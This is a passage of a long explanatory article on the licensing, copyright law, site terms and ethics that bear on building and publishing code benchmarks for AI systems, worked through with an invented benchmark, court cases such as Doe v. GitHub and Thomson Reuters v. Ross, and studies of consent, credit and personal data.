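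The main check covered only the 28,724 chains in which all three parts were labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. It used ScanCode to scan licence files, notices and READMEs. A licence text counted as present if the scanner found at least 90% of it, and a copyright notice counted if it named a rights holder.

| What the scan found | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
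| Licence text | 36 (3.5%) | 171 (4.2%) | 15,081 (91.9%) |
| Copyright notice | 30 (3.0%) | 197 (4.8%) | 12,537 (76.4%) |
| Both | 23 (2.3%) | 132 (3.2%) | 12,172 (74.2%) |

The headline figure, that 96.5% of permissively labelled datasets lack the licence text, therefore describes 1,015 datasets, including some well-known ones. Anthropic's `hh-rlhf`, labelled MIT, has no full licence text, and OpenAssistant's `oasst1` includes the Apache text but names no copyright holder. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations, seven had both the full licence text and a named copyright holder.

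Jewitt and colleagues also took the few datasets and models with complete documents and looked for the same copyright notice in the models and applications that used them. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases (28%), and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 (6%).

The result for datasets is well supported, because searching by file name missed every licence in only five of 345 dataset repositories tested, far too few to explain a gap of 96.5%. The comparison with applications is weaker. The researchers took each application's licence label from the same scan of its files, so an application without any licence text was unlikely to enter the sample. The study also makes a fairer comparison, in which 96.5% of datasets and 39.8% of applications lack a separate licence file.

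The figures also do not count breaches. An owner who uploads their own dataset under an MIT label breaks no condition by leaving out the licence text, since the conditions bind other people who redistribute the dataset. Apache-2.0 requires people to keep existing notices, so if the owner never wrote a copyright line, there is none to keep. The 6% is also a poor measure of wrongdoing because an application can use a model without distributing it, as with the figures on licence drift. Jewitt and colleagues argue that missing documents may put reuse outside the licence. That seems too strong where the owner chose the label, because "MIT" refers to a well-known text and is good evidence of permission. Jewitt and colleagues say that they are not lawyers and do not decide whether a dataset's licence binds a model.

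The study's sample is limited to three licences and leaves out Creative Commons, which is common for data. It also includes only models whose makers declared their training data, about 7% of models on Hugging Face. Some uploaders may have chosen the wrong label.

Builders of code benchmarks have more reason to worry about missing licence notices than most uploaders in the audit, because they publish code that other people own and leaving out a notice can breach its licence. In the audit, 97% of the datasets and models on Hugging Face kept their licence information in the README, where the site displays a label. Choosing "MIT" for that label does not add the licence text or the source projects' copyright lines.

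### Copies and pointers

A benchmark's builder can publish copies of the code, as *DDBench* does with its snapshots, or only a pointer to the repository and commit. A pointer does not distribute the code, so the licence's conditions on copies do not apply to it. Copies are safer for reproduction because the project's owners cannot later change or delete them.

SWE-bench includes copies of the patches and tests but only points to the rest of the code. Its builders also publish the mirrors of the repositories it points to, and these are complete public copies, so the licence conditions still apply. A pure pointer release links to the project's own site and leaves out patches and tests, since these also quote the code.

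### Releasing the invented benchmark

The builders of the invented benchmark keep the 80 held-out tasks on their own machines, so they need a release plan only for the 200 public ones. The custom licence lets anyone download, run and modify the code for research but does not allow redistribution, and the code's owners refuse to make an exception.

| Licence of the repository | Public tasks | What the builders publish |
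|---|---|---|
| MIT, BSD or Apache-2.0 | 149 | Patches, tests and images with full snapshots and notices |
| GPL | 33 | The same, with the patches and any new tests under the GPL |
| Custom | 18 | Commit identifiers, test names, checksums and a fetch script |
| None | 0 | Only the identifiers of the 20 withdrawn tasks |

The `notices` folder described in the datasheet has a subfolder for each repository whose code the builders distribute, and it now also holds any `NOTICE` file. Its longest text, GPL-3.0, is about 35 kilobytes, so including the folder in the dataset and in every image takes almost no space. The 30 tasks with a GPL file in an MIT repository carry both licences.

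The builders mark each edited test with their name, the date and a short description of the change. They put their own issue descriptions and metadata under CC-BY-4.0, and say on the dataset's front page that this licence does not cover the projects' code. Each image comes with a list of its system packages and the addresses of their source code.

For the 18 custom-licence tasks, the builders publish an image with Python and the required libraries but without the project. The fetch script completes it on the user's machine:

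1. It downloads the image by its digest.
2. It clones the repository from the project's own site and checks out the recorded commit.
3. It compares the base commit with the merge commit to recreate the reference patch and the tests, and checks both against the published checksums.
4. It installs the project in the image.
5. It runs the tests before and after applying the reference patch and compares the verdicts with the recorded ones.

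The user now has the same code as the builders, although the builders have not distributed any of it. They must also correct the two datasheet entries in which they promised one image per task and a mirror of all 11 repositories, and keep their mirror of the custom-licence project private.

### What the fetch script costs

The main drawback is that 18 tasks now depend on someone else's website. If the project's owners delete the repository or rewrite its history, step 2 fails and nobody outside the builders' group can run the tasks. The script can fall back on Software Heritage, the public archive, but the archive may not hold the commit.

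Suppose all 18 tasks disappear. The baseline system had solved 102 of the 200 public tasks (51.0%), including 11 of these 18, so its score on the remaining tasks would be 91 of 182 (50.0%). The change is small because the system did about as well on the lost tasks as on the others. Another system that had also scored 51.0% could end up with a score from 46.2%, if it had solved all 18, to 56.0%, if it had solved none. A group that tests a new system on the remaining 182 tasks cannot fairly compare its score with the old results on all 200.

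Even while the repository remains online, users no longer run identical images, because each user installs the project separately and the finished image normally gets a different digest each time. Step 5 catches an installation that changes the verdict on the reference patch, but not a difference that affects only some other patch, such as one that uses a function the developers' fix never calls. The script also needs internet access, so groups that test systems on isolated machines must run it beforehand and store the results.

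The builders can avoid most of the damage by reporting two public scores, one for the 182 tasks published in full and one for all 200. They should treat the first as the main score, since others can still reproduce it if the custom-licence project disappears. Dropping the 18 tasks would be simpler and shrink the public split by 9%. Keeping them is worthwhile only if they test something that tasks from the other ten projects do not.

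## What copyright law and site terms allow when the licence does not settle it

A licence can leave open what a benchmark's builders may do in three situations. The owners may never have granted one, as with the 20 withdrawn tasks of the invented benchmark. They may have refused the use in question, as with the 18 custom-licence tasks. Or the builders may have broken a condition of their licence. In each case, the builders can use the code only as far as copyright law allows without permission.

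Copyright reserves certain acts to the owner, mainly copying, adapting and distributing a work. Work on a benchmark involves four activities that people often run together, although the law treats them differently:

- copying repositories to find tasks and build environments
- publishing tasks, snapshots or images
- running models on the tasks
- training models on them

No court in the United States or the European Union appears to have ruled on whether testing an AI system on someone else's code needs permission. The closest decisions concern plagiarism detection, reverse engineering and training, so any answer for benchmarks relies on analogy.

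### How a broken condition becomes infringement

The leading American case on open-source conditions, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, concerned JMRI, a free model-railway program run by Robert Jacobsen and released under the Artistic License. A company owned by Matthew Katzer copied some of JMRI's files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the licence required.

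The district court saw this as a broken promise, which would leave Jacobsen with a claim under contract law. Such a claim is worth little to people who give their software away, since they lose no sales. On appeal in 2008, the Federal Circuit treated the licence terms as conditions instead. Someone who breaks a promise in a licence still has the licence, but someone who ignores a condition is copying without permission, which is infringement. The court relied on the words "provided that" in the licence, and reasoned that authors who charge nothing still benefit from credit because it brings them users and contributors. In 2010 Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 to settle the case.

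The MIT and BSD licences use similar wording, so a benchmark that leaves out their notices risks the same result. However, in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about automated play in an online game, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term concerns one of the owner's exclusive rights. A ban on publishing test results would probably not meet that requirement, because publishing a score copies nothing.

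### Fair use, factor by factor

A builder who has no licence, or has lost one, can still rely on fair use in the United States. Section 107 of the Copyright Act gives research, teaching and criticism as examples of purposes that may qualify, and lists four factors for courts to weigh together.

**Purpose and character of the use.** A benchmark's builders copy a program to measure AI systems, whereas its developers published it for practical use. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the Fourth Circuit accepted a similar difference in purpose when it held that the company behind the plagiarism checker Turnitin could store whole student essays for comparison, even though it did so for profit and the students objected. This supports building a benchmark and running models on it. The argument is weaker for publishing a full container image, because anyone who downloads it can use the program for its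 original purpose.

The nature of the work, one of the fair-use factors, favours all four activities because copyright protects functional works such as code less strongly than novels or films. The Supreme Court relied partly on this in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) when it allowed Google to reuse about 11,500 lines of Java interface code. The factor also favours using most issue text, which usually consists of facts about a bug.

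**Amount copied.** A test environment needs the whole repository. Copying all of it counts against the builder, but less so if the purpose requires it. In two reverse-engineering cases, *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the Ninth Circuit accepted copies of entire programs because the defendants needed them to study how the programs worked. Ian Ballon, a copyright lawyer, told the Daily Journal that courts have treated intermediate copies like these as fair if the final product is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose. Courts also consider how much of the copied material reaches the public, so publishing a short patch is much easier to defend than publishing a full snapshot.

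**Effect on the market.** A benchmark that contains Django does not reduce demand for Django. But a benchmark could hurt an owner who sells licences for the code it contains, as the vendor of MUI X does. Owners may also argue that they have lost licence fees for evaluation use. The proprietary code in SWE-Bench Pro's private set suggests that a market for evaluation licences may be forming. Courts count lost fees in markets that already exist or are likely to develop, but not every imaginable fee, since then no use would ever be fair.

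Building and running a benchmark are probably fair use, even with unlicensed code from a public repository, but publishing complete snapshots without permission probably is not.

Training is the most disputed of the four. In 2025 a federal judge in California held that Meta's training on books by 13 authors was fair use. The authors later asked for permission to appeal because other judges had ruled differently, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. A second judge in the same district also found Anthropic's training to be fair use in 2025, but refused to excuse its collection of pirated books. That distinction helps builders who take code only from repositories their owners made public.

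### Copying to build a competitor

The first appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training rejected the defence, in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judgment. Ross, a start-up, wanted a search tool that would answer legal questions with passages from judgments. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages labelled by relevance. The contractor's writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions.

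The district judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and found that the writers had copied 2,243 of them. He ruled in February 2025 that the nature of the headnotes favoured Ross because they involve little creativity, and that the amount that reached the public favoured Ross because its customers never saw them. Purpose and market effect favoured Thomson Reuters and outweighed the other two factors. Bibas set aside the reverse-engineering cases, partly because they concerned computer code that the defendants had to copy to reach its functional elements. A benchmark builder can use that distinction, since a code benchmark involves code that has to run.

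In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, three Third Circuit judges held that the Westlaw headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Ross did not dispute the copying on appeal. The judges stressed that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for a highly similar purpose. Ross had advertised its prices against Westlaw's, and some law firms had switched.

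Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for a rights holders' group, argues that the ruling is bad for companies sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and objects to its treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Ross's tool retrieved existing passages and generated no text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative-AI case, although copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately.

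Most code benchmarks differ greatly from these facts, because the developers whose code they copy, such as those of a web framework, do not sell benchmarks. The closest parallel is a benchmark copied from another benchmark. Rewritten issue descriptions and difficulty labels resemble headnotes, since both are short editorial additions, written to guidelines, to material that others may use. A company that copied them from a commercial benchmark to sell a rival one would be in much the same position as Ross. A company that used Consul's code to tune a product that competes with Consul might be too. Testing such a product on the code, without training on it, is easier to defend, but under the ruling the competing purpose would still count seriously against it.

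A company cannot safely avoid the problem by hiring a contractor. Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractor's copying, so the court did not have to decide whether it was. A company that orders benchmark tasks from a supplier should still ask where they came from.

### The European exceptions for text and data mining

EU law lists specific exceptions to copyright instead of having a general fair-use defence. The two most relevant are in the 2019 copyright directive and cover text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends.

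Article 3 lets research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions copy works to which they have lawful access and keep the copies for research, including to verify results. Owners cannot opt out, and contract terms that remove this right are unenforceable. Article 4 applies to everyone, including companies, but they may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out of Article 4 by reserving their rights, using machine-readable means for online content.

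Article 4 explicitly covers the reproduction right in computer programs, but Article 3 does not mention the software directive. On a literal reading, a university that mines source code must therefore rely on Article 4, respect opt-outs and eventually delete its copies. Article 3 would still cover issue text. National laws may differ in detail, so researchers need to check the law of their own country.

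It is also unclear how much of the work on a benchmark counts as mining. Searching pull requests for suitable tasks fits the definition easily, but running a model on those tasks fits less well because the resulting score is information about the model. A builder could reply that the definition does not restrict what the information is about. The time limit is a harder objection to answer, because builders need to keep their copies for years.

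One German case supports the first step, downloading the works. LAION, a non-profit organisation, downloaded images to check that they matched their captions, then published a dataset of links and captions. A photographer sued over the download. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that the German version of the research exception covered it, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. LAION's release resembles a benchmark that publishes only commit identifiers. The case does not help builders who publish the code itself, because neither Article 3 nor Article 4 covers distribution.

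The software directive also lets people with a right to use a program run it and study how it works. This covers running tests on code under any licence that permits use. Code with no licence comes with no stated right to use it, so a benchmark builder would have to argue that owners who put code on a public site implicitly allow visitors to run it.

| Activity without a licence | United States | European Union |
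|---|---|---|
| Copying to build | Probably fair use | Article 4, unless the owner has opted out; storage time is limited |
| Publishing copies | Doubtful for full snapshots, arguable for short patches | Needs permission |
| Running models | Probably fair use, but no ruling | Unclear, and no ruling |
| Training | Courts disagree | Article 4, unless the owner has opted out |

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the European text and data mining exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce. The same might apply to code that a model has memorised and can reproduce.

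### *Doe v. GitHub*

The most important case about AI and public code concerns missing attribution. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, two coding tools that share a model. According to the complaint, the companies trained Copilot on all available public GitHub repositories, and it sometimes reproduces code "essentially verbatim" without the author's name, copyright notice or licence terms.

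The complaint does not claim copyright infringement. Its main claim relies on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The section prohibits intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms, and distributing copies known to have lost it. It applies only if the person also knows, or has reason to know, that this will cause or hide infringement. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, which makes the section attractive to authors who earn nothing from their code.

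The district court dismissed this claim, and the programmers appealed before the rest of the case was finished. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), decided on 16 September, Judge Eric Miller first accepted that the programmers had standing because they faced a substantial risk of injury. The panel then considered two theories of how the information was lost.

Under the "output" theory, Copilot breaks the law when it produces someone's code without the notice. The programmers argued that the statute does not require an identical copy, but the court held that the claim failed for another reason. By the programmers' own account, Copilot creates new works that never contained the copyright management information (CMI), so it has nothing to remove. A valid claim must allege that the defendants "removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works", not just that a similar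 work lacks the notice.

Under the "input" theory, the companies removed the notices earlier, from the copies they used for training. This would clearly be removal from an existing copy. But the court found that the programmers had forfeited the argument by not raising it properly, so it did not rule on the theory, and other plaintiffs can still try it. In December 2025 a New York judge allowed claims for the intentional removal of copyright management information to proceed against OpenAI, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. Defendants can cite a June 2025 order in the authors' case against Meta, in which the Northern District of California (2025) found no liability under section 1202(b) where the underlying copying was fair use.

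Two contract claims remain in the district court, one for breach of the open-source licences and one for selling licensed material. The first will matter to benchmark builders because it concerns whether people who reuse code without its notices are liable under the licence itself. Under *Jacobsen*, such reuse may be copyright infringement, but these programmers pleaded only breach of contract.

The technology industry reads the ruling as a victory for AI training. In *Doe v. Github* (2026), CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief for the companies, takes the ruling to mean that the statute imposes no duty to add notices to new works that merely resemble old ones. However, CCIA acknowledges that AI-generated code can still lead to liability and that close similarity can be circumstantial evidence that notices were removed. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*,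 Mullin (2026), writing for the digital-rights group EFF, calls the ruling a win for programmers and internet users in general. The plaintiffs had insisted in their briefs that they were not seeking a general right to attribution and that they had alleged removal of notices from an existing work.

Before the ruling, Bersh (2026) proposed a narrower compromise in the *Stanford Law Review* that would impose liability only for outputs that match the training data exactly. Within a day of the ruling, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who say that Anthropic removed copyright information from song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

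### Does cutting out a function remove its notice?

Some benchmarks ask a system to write a missing function. To make such a task, a builder's script copies 30 lines from a source file into the task record. If the copyright notice is at the top of the file, the script does not copy it. The record then contains someone's code without their name, which is the harm the programmers alleged against Copilot.

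The reason the claim against Copilot failed does not fit this case well. The script starts with a full copy of the code, including the notice, and ends with an exact copy of part of the code. It also records the file and the commit, so nobody has to infer from similarity where the lines came from. Even the narrow reading of section 1202(b) that Authors Alliance (2025) supported in its brief in the Copilot case covers removal during unlawful copying of "exact copies or large excerpts". A set of functions cut from one project could well qualify as a large excerpt.

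The builder has two good replies. First, the original file still has its notice and the 30 lines never contained one, so the script arguably omitted the notice without removing it. Second, in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), a case about software that stripped metadata from photographs, the Ninth Circuit required evidence that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would make infringement likely. A builder can make infringement less likely by giving the repository, commit and licence for every task. Putting a single Creative Commons licence on the whole set makes it more likely, because users may reuse the code without the required notices.

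The way the builder makes the excerpt also matters.

| What the builder does | How close it is to removal from an existing copy |
|---|---|
| Copies a whole file and deletes the header | This is removal |
| Cuts a function out of a file that has a header | Close, but open to argument |
| Exports a patch that starts far below the header | Further away, since the tool selects only changed lines |
| Copies a function whose only notice is in a separate `LICENSE` file | Further still |
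| Has a model write a new function with the same behaviour | Similar to Copilot's output |

Cutting out functions and dropping their notices is thus closer to removal than Copilot's output was. A builder who documents the sources is still unlikely to be liable, and if the copying is fair use, the reasoning in the Meta case would also protect them. But the possible damages are large compared with the effort of including a `notices` folder, which avoids this risk. If the invented benchmark had published its 182 full tasks without notices, and a court had counted one violation per task, damages would range from $455,000 to $4.55 million.

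### What GitHub's terms add

Copyright law governs the relationship between builders and the owners of the code. GitHub's terms are a separate contract with everyone who uses the site. This section describes the rules in force in 2025. GitHub revises its terms, so builders should save a dated copy when they collect their tasks.

GitHub's acceptable use policies allow researchers to use public, non-personal information from the site if any resulting publications are open access. This applies whether they scrape the pages or use GitHub's API, which the policies do not count as scraping. The policies prohibit using the information for spam and selling personal information, for instance to recruiters. A university that publishes its benchmark paper openly meets the open-access condition. A company that builds a private benchmark and publishes nothing gets no clear permission from the research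 clause, even if the code's licences allow everything it does.

Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, which is separate from copyright infringement because GitHub does not own the code. The usual penalty is account suspension. It is uncertain whether a site could also win damages in the United States. In 2022 a court found that the data company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping, but in 2024 another judge held that copyright law overrode similar claims by X against the scraping company Bright Data. In Europe, a site's terms cannot take away the research exception in Article 3, but they can restrict mining under Article 4, the exception that explicitly covers code.

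GitHub's terms of service also let other users view and fork a public repository that has no licence, but only through the site. This permission does not allow a builder to put the code in a container image on another site. People who add content to a licensed repository agree to license it on the same terms, but it is debatable whether this covers issue text. A builder who wants certainty can link to the issue and write a new description.

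The right to fork fixes the main weakness of the invented benchmark's fetch script. The builders fork the custom-licence project on GitHub and add the fork's address to the script as a fallback. If the owners delete their repository, GitHub normally keeps the public forks, so users can still download the commits. The custom licence already allows them to run the code for research. The fallback works only if the uploader had the right to upload the code, and a takedown notice could still remove the fork.

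The 20 unlicensed tasks could return in the same way. If they all joined the public split, the baseline's public score would rise from 51.0% to 52.7% (116 of 220). But users have no permission to run this project on their own machines, so each of them would have to rely on fair use or on Article 4, and a company in Europe would first have to check whether the owners had opted out. That is a lot to ask of every user for 20 more tasks, so the builders keep them out of the release and run them only on their own machines, as a private check left out of all published scores.

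## What benchmark builders owe the people who wrote the code

A builder can obey every licence and still treat the code's authors badly. A licence settles who may copy the code, but not whether its authors want to help test AI systems, who gets credit for a fix, or what should happen to the e-mail address stored with it.

### Is an open licence consent?

Suppose the developers of one of the MIT-licensed projects in the invented benchmark chose that licence in 2012, when no company was testing language models on code. Many builders would say the licence is all the consent they need. *Long Code Arena* relied on the projects' permissive licences and neither notified the developers nor asked for their consent.

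The commenter rgmoore defended this view on LWN (2026), a news site about Linux and free software. rgmoore counts training a model on source code as an exercise of "freedom 1", free software's freedom to study a program and change it. The case for benchmarks is even stronger, because their users mostly copy and run the code, and the other freedoms cover running a program for any purpose and sharing copies. Authors who want to approve each purpose can write a custom licence, as one owner in the invented benchmark did.

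Some programmers also welcome language models. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, sees them as a democratising technology, much like open source in the 1990s, according to the essay *Histomat of F/OSS* (2026).

BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, let developers withdraw their openly licensed code from The Stack, its collection of public code for training models. An open-source licence usually shows a willingness to share, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), but many developers chose theirs before the recent advances in code models. In a survey described in *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), one developer who had withdrawn their code wanted models to train only on volunteered code, with no exception for MIT-licensed code released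 before language models spread.

In *AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship*, Justine Tunney (2024), who publishes code under the permissive ISC licence, describes the reward as respect, since people see the author's name at the top of each file. Someone who gets similar code from a model usually sees no name, so the author loses that respect.

One reply is that a licence for any purpose would be of little use if it covered only the purposes its author had foreseen. Tunney's complaint is also about training, which loses the author's name, whereas a benchmark can keep it. But credit does not answer authors who object to improving AI products at all, and a benchmark does help companies improve them. On balance, the licence gives builders permission, so they need not ask again. But it is poor evidence of what an author thinks today, so builders should tell the project about the benchmark and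 explain how to object.

### What surveys have found

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked AI practitioners and members of the public whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. It found that 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public were in favour. The question covered public data in general, and an open licence is arguably explicit consent, so the 4% does not measure public opinion on training with MIT-licensed code.

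Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues surveyed 574 developers for *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI* (2024) and found varied opinions on who should own AI-generated code or be paid for it. They recruited people who had shown an interest in 30 projects related to AI coding tools, so critics of such tools are probably under-represented.

Xu and colleagues surveyed only 32 people, mostly researchers. Six of them had withdrawn code from The Stack, and three of those six wanted an opt-in system, in which nobody uses code until its author agrees. The survey also asked when in building a model the rights of the people behind the data matter. Twenty-one participants ticked data collection, ten ticked model evaluation, and ten ticked "all of the above". This weakly suggests that people worry less about testing than about training, although building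 a benchmark also involves collecting data.

### Credit for each task

A benchmark can credit its sources with one line per repository or one entry per task. One line per repository, together with the notices, normally satisfies the licence. In the invented benchmark, that means 11 lines crediting the projects but not the 118 developers who wrote the 200 public fixes.

Task-level credit needs only one more column, with a link to each task's pull request. The pull request page shows the author, and usually the reviewers and the original bug report, under the names these people chose. The builders must hide the link from the system under test, because the page also shows the solution. Publishing links for the 80 held-out tasks would reveal the tasks, so the builders credit only the repositories until they retire those tasks.

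Links also avoid a conflict between credit and privacy. *The thorny problem of authorship in a world of AI* quotes Tunney's suspicion that people who train AI models treat authors' names in open-source files as personal information. A builder who removes names to protect people also removes their credit. Developers who want their names in the benchmark can ask to join a list of contributors.

### Names and e-mail addresses

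A mirror or image with a project's full history contains the name and e-mail address of everyone who contributed. Issues can contain user names, file paths and server addresses. When the developers of the code model *SantaCoder* (2023) labelled a sample of files, they looked for names, e-mail addresses, user names, server addresses, passwords and access keys, but not file paths.

*Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) treats data protection and copyright as two separate risks. An MIT licence does not settle who may collect contributors' names or for what purpose. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even if that person made it public. The information is still covered if a name is replaced with an ID that someone can trace back to the person.

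Builders who fall under the GDPR therefore need a legal basis, most likely "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their purpose against the interests of the people concerned. They must normally inform those people unless this would take disproportionate effort, an exception that especially helps researchers. People can also object or ask for erasure, though the rules give researchers some leeway here too. Hughes and colleagues describe the rules for collecting public code as still evolving.

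Git and the MIT licence limit which personal details builders can remove. Git includes the author's name and email address when it computes a commit's identifier, so deleting them changes the identifiers of that commit and all later ones. The MIT licence requires copies to keep the copyright line, which often names a person. A reasonable compromise is to leave these details where the developers put them but never to extract names and addresses into a searchable table.

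Issue text is easier to clean. BigCode found existing detection tools inadequate for its code files, so it paid 1,399 people to label personal data in 12,000 samples. The detector it trained on those samples scored 90% on F1, a measure that counts both missed items and false alarms. A benchmark is small enough for a person to read every issue instead. The builders of the invented benchmark replace personal details in 14 issues with placeholders and correct the datasheet, which now lists 238 original texts, 14 redacted ones and 28 with added information.

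### Issues written by other people

The person who reported a bug often has no other connection with the project and never chose its licence. They wanted the bug fixed, and may have pasted in part of an employer's log to help.

BigCode released a 54-gigabyte set of GitHub issues and also applied its opt-out system to them. That system lets a repository's owner opt out and checks that the request comes from the owner's account, so it is unclear how someone who reported a bug in another person's project would get their text removed.

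The invented benchmark's datasheet has a similar gap, because people have to write in with the repository and commit, and someone who only filed an issue has no commit. The builders should accept the issue's address too. They could also rewrite every issue using the original issues, commits and pull requests, as Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) did in *SWE-Bench Pro*. This removes the reporter's words but takes a lot of work. For most short technical reports, redaction and a link are enough.

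### Security flaws

Some benchmark tasks contain security flaws because they use code from before a security fix. If the fix has been public for years, an image with the old version adds little risk, though the builders should warn users not to deploy it.

Unfixed flaws need more care. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected developers' sessions with AI coding agents and ran Semgrep, an automatic code checker, on the resulting commits. Semgrep flagged 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines where agents wrote nearly all the code, and 0.12 where people wrote all of it. Such averages are harmless to publish, but a list of the affected files could help attackers. The ethics statement in *SWE-chat* covers licences, personal data and passwords, but not reporting flaws to the developers.

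Benchmark builders who find a security flaw should report it privately to the maintainers and hold back the details for an agreed period, often 90 days. They should do the same with a working password or access key, because deleting it from the dataset leaves it exposed in the public repository.

### Opting out, selling and being asked

According to *The Stack* (2022), developers who wanted their code removed originally filled in a form with their GitHub username and e-mail address, and BigCode checked the requests by hand. BigCode later simplified this with a website called "Am I in The Stack", which shows developers which of their repositories the dataset contains and gives them a link for sending a removal request through GitHub. A program checks that the username matches. BigCode then leaves the code out of the next version and keeps a record so that the code does not return. Users of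 the dataset must agree to update their copies.

Few people used BigCode's opt-out system. *SantaCoder* reports that BigCode had received nine requests by the end of October 2022 and removed 138 repositories as a result. By the time BigCode prepared the data for its StarCoder model in 2023, 44 people had opted out. For the next version, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that BigCode removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. These held 22,066 files, about 0.003% of the dataset.

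The low numbers may mean that most authors don't mind, but most developers have probably never heard of the website. In workshops and interviews with 50 people, BigCode found mostly neutral to positive feelings, and nobody it interviewed wanted to opt out. However, people who attend open-data workshops are likely to be sympathetic. Those who did opt out gave reasons such as the lack of payment and a preference for opt-in. Hughes and colleagues also point out that an opt-out does not cover copies of the code in other people's repositories.

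Benchmark builders can instead pay for code. One of the three sets in SWE-Bench Pro contains 276 tasks from 18 private repositories, whose code Deng and colleagues bought from startups. The startups agreed to the sale, but a company normally owns what its employees write, so the engineers may have had no say and no share of the money. The builders also cannot publish the code, so outsiders cannot check the scores.

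A simpler option is to write to the maintainers. BigCode could hardly contact the owners of millions of repositories, but SWE-bench draws on only 12 and the invented benchmark on 11. The invented benchmark's builders write to all 11 projects a month before release, explain the plan and invite objections. Seven reply and raise none. The four that do not reply supply 83 of the 280 tasks, so a strict opt-in rule would remove 30% of the benchmark.

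| Approach | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out after release | Repository owner | Owners must hear about it, and removals change the scores |
| Purchase | Company that owns the code | The code stays private, and its authors may have no say |
| Letter before release | Maintainers | Maintainers cannot speak for every contributor |
| Opt-in | Maintainers or individual authors | Silence counts as refusal |

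For a small public benchmark, the best approach is to write to the projects before release and let them opt out afterwards. If a project objects before release, the builders lose some tasks. A later objection can be much more disruptive, because a single project may supply 40 tasks, or 14% of the total, and removing them would mean recalculating everyone's published scores.

### When the source is a working session

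Developers choose to publish the code in their public repositories, but a recorded session with an AI coding agent also contains what they typed while working, including half-formed plans, mistakes and complaints.

*SWE-chat* contains almost 18,000 such sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had recorded the sessions with a tool called Entire and pushed the records to a public branch. Baumann and colleagues found these repositories through GitHub's search, kept those whose licences allow redistribution, and removed personal data and passwords with automatic tools. Stanford's ethics board reviewed the study and judged it exempt.

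The developers agreed to public recording, which does not imply that they agreed to join a research dataset. Baumann and colleagues also had language models rate each session's success and label its user as an "expert nitpicker", "vague requester", "mind changer" or "other". They warn against taking such labels at face value, but an employer who recognised the repository could still look up how a developer had been classified.

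Consent is weaker still for much of the material in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). It combines 5,785 sessions from *SWE-chat* with 14,789 found by searching GitHub for chat logs that the tool SpecStory saves in a project folder. Some developers may have published that folder without thinking about what was in it.

In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turned an earlier release of *SWE-chat* into CropChat, a benchmark of 242 tasks from 61 repositories. A language model reads the sessions behind a piece of work and writes a single task description. In 87.6% of the tasks in CropChat and its private companion set, the description depends on something the developer said after the opening message. Each requirement cites the part of the conversation that supports it, which provides excellent provenance but also ties the task to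 one person's remarks.

Lu and colleagues made a further pass to remove personal identifiers and deleted the raw session logs from the repositories. They also excluded 964 sessions because of the projects' licences and 156 because they could no longer reach the repository. Excluding unreachable repositories is also useful because it leaves out developers who have deleted their projects or made them private. Lu and colleagues rely for permission on the open licence of *SWE-chat*, which lets others build new databases from it. That licence covers the database as a collection, but not any rights the developers hold in their own messages. Asking the developers again would be better, and it is feasible for 61 repositories.

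The companion set, CropEnterprise, has 56 tasks from recorded sessions inside a company. Lu and colleagues state that they will not release the set and that all "data owners" authorised its use. It is unclear whether these owners are the engineers or their employer. This matters because an engineer may find it hard to refuse an employer's request.

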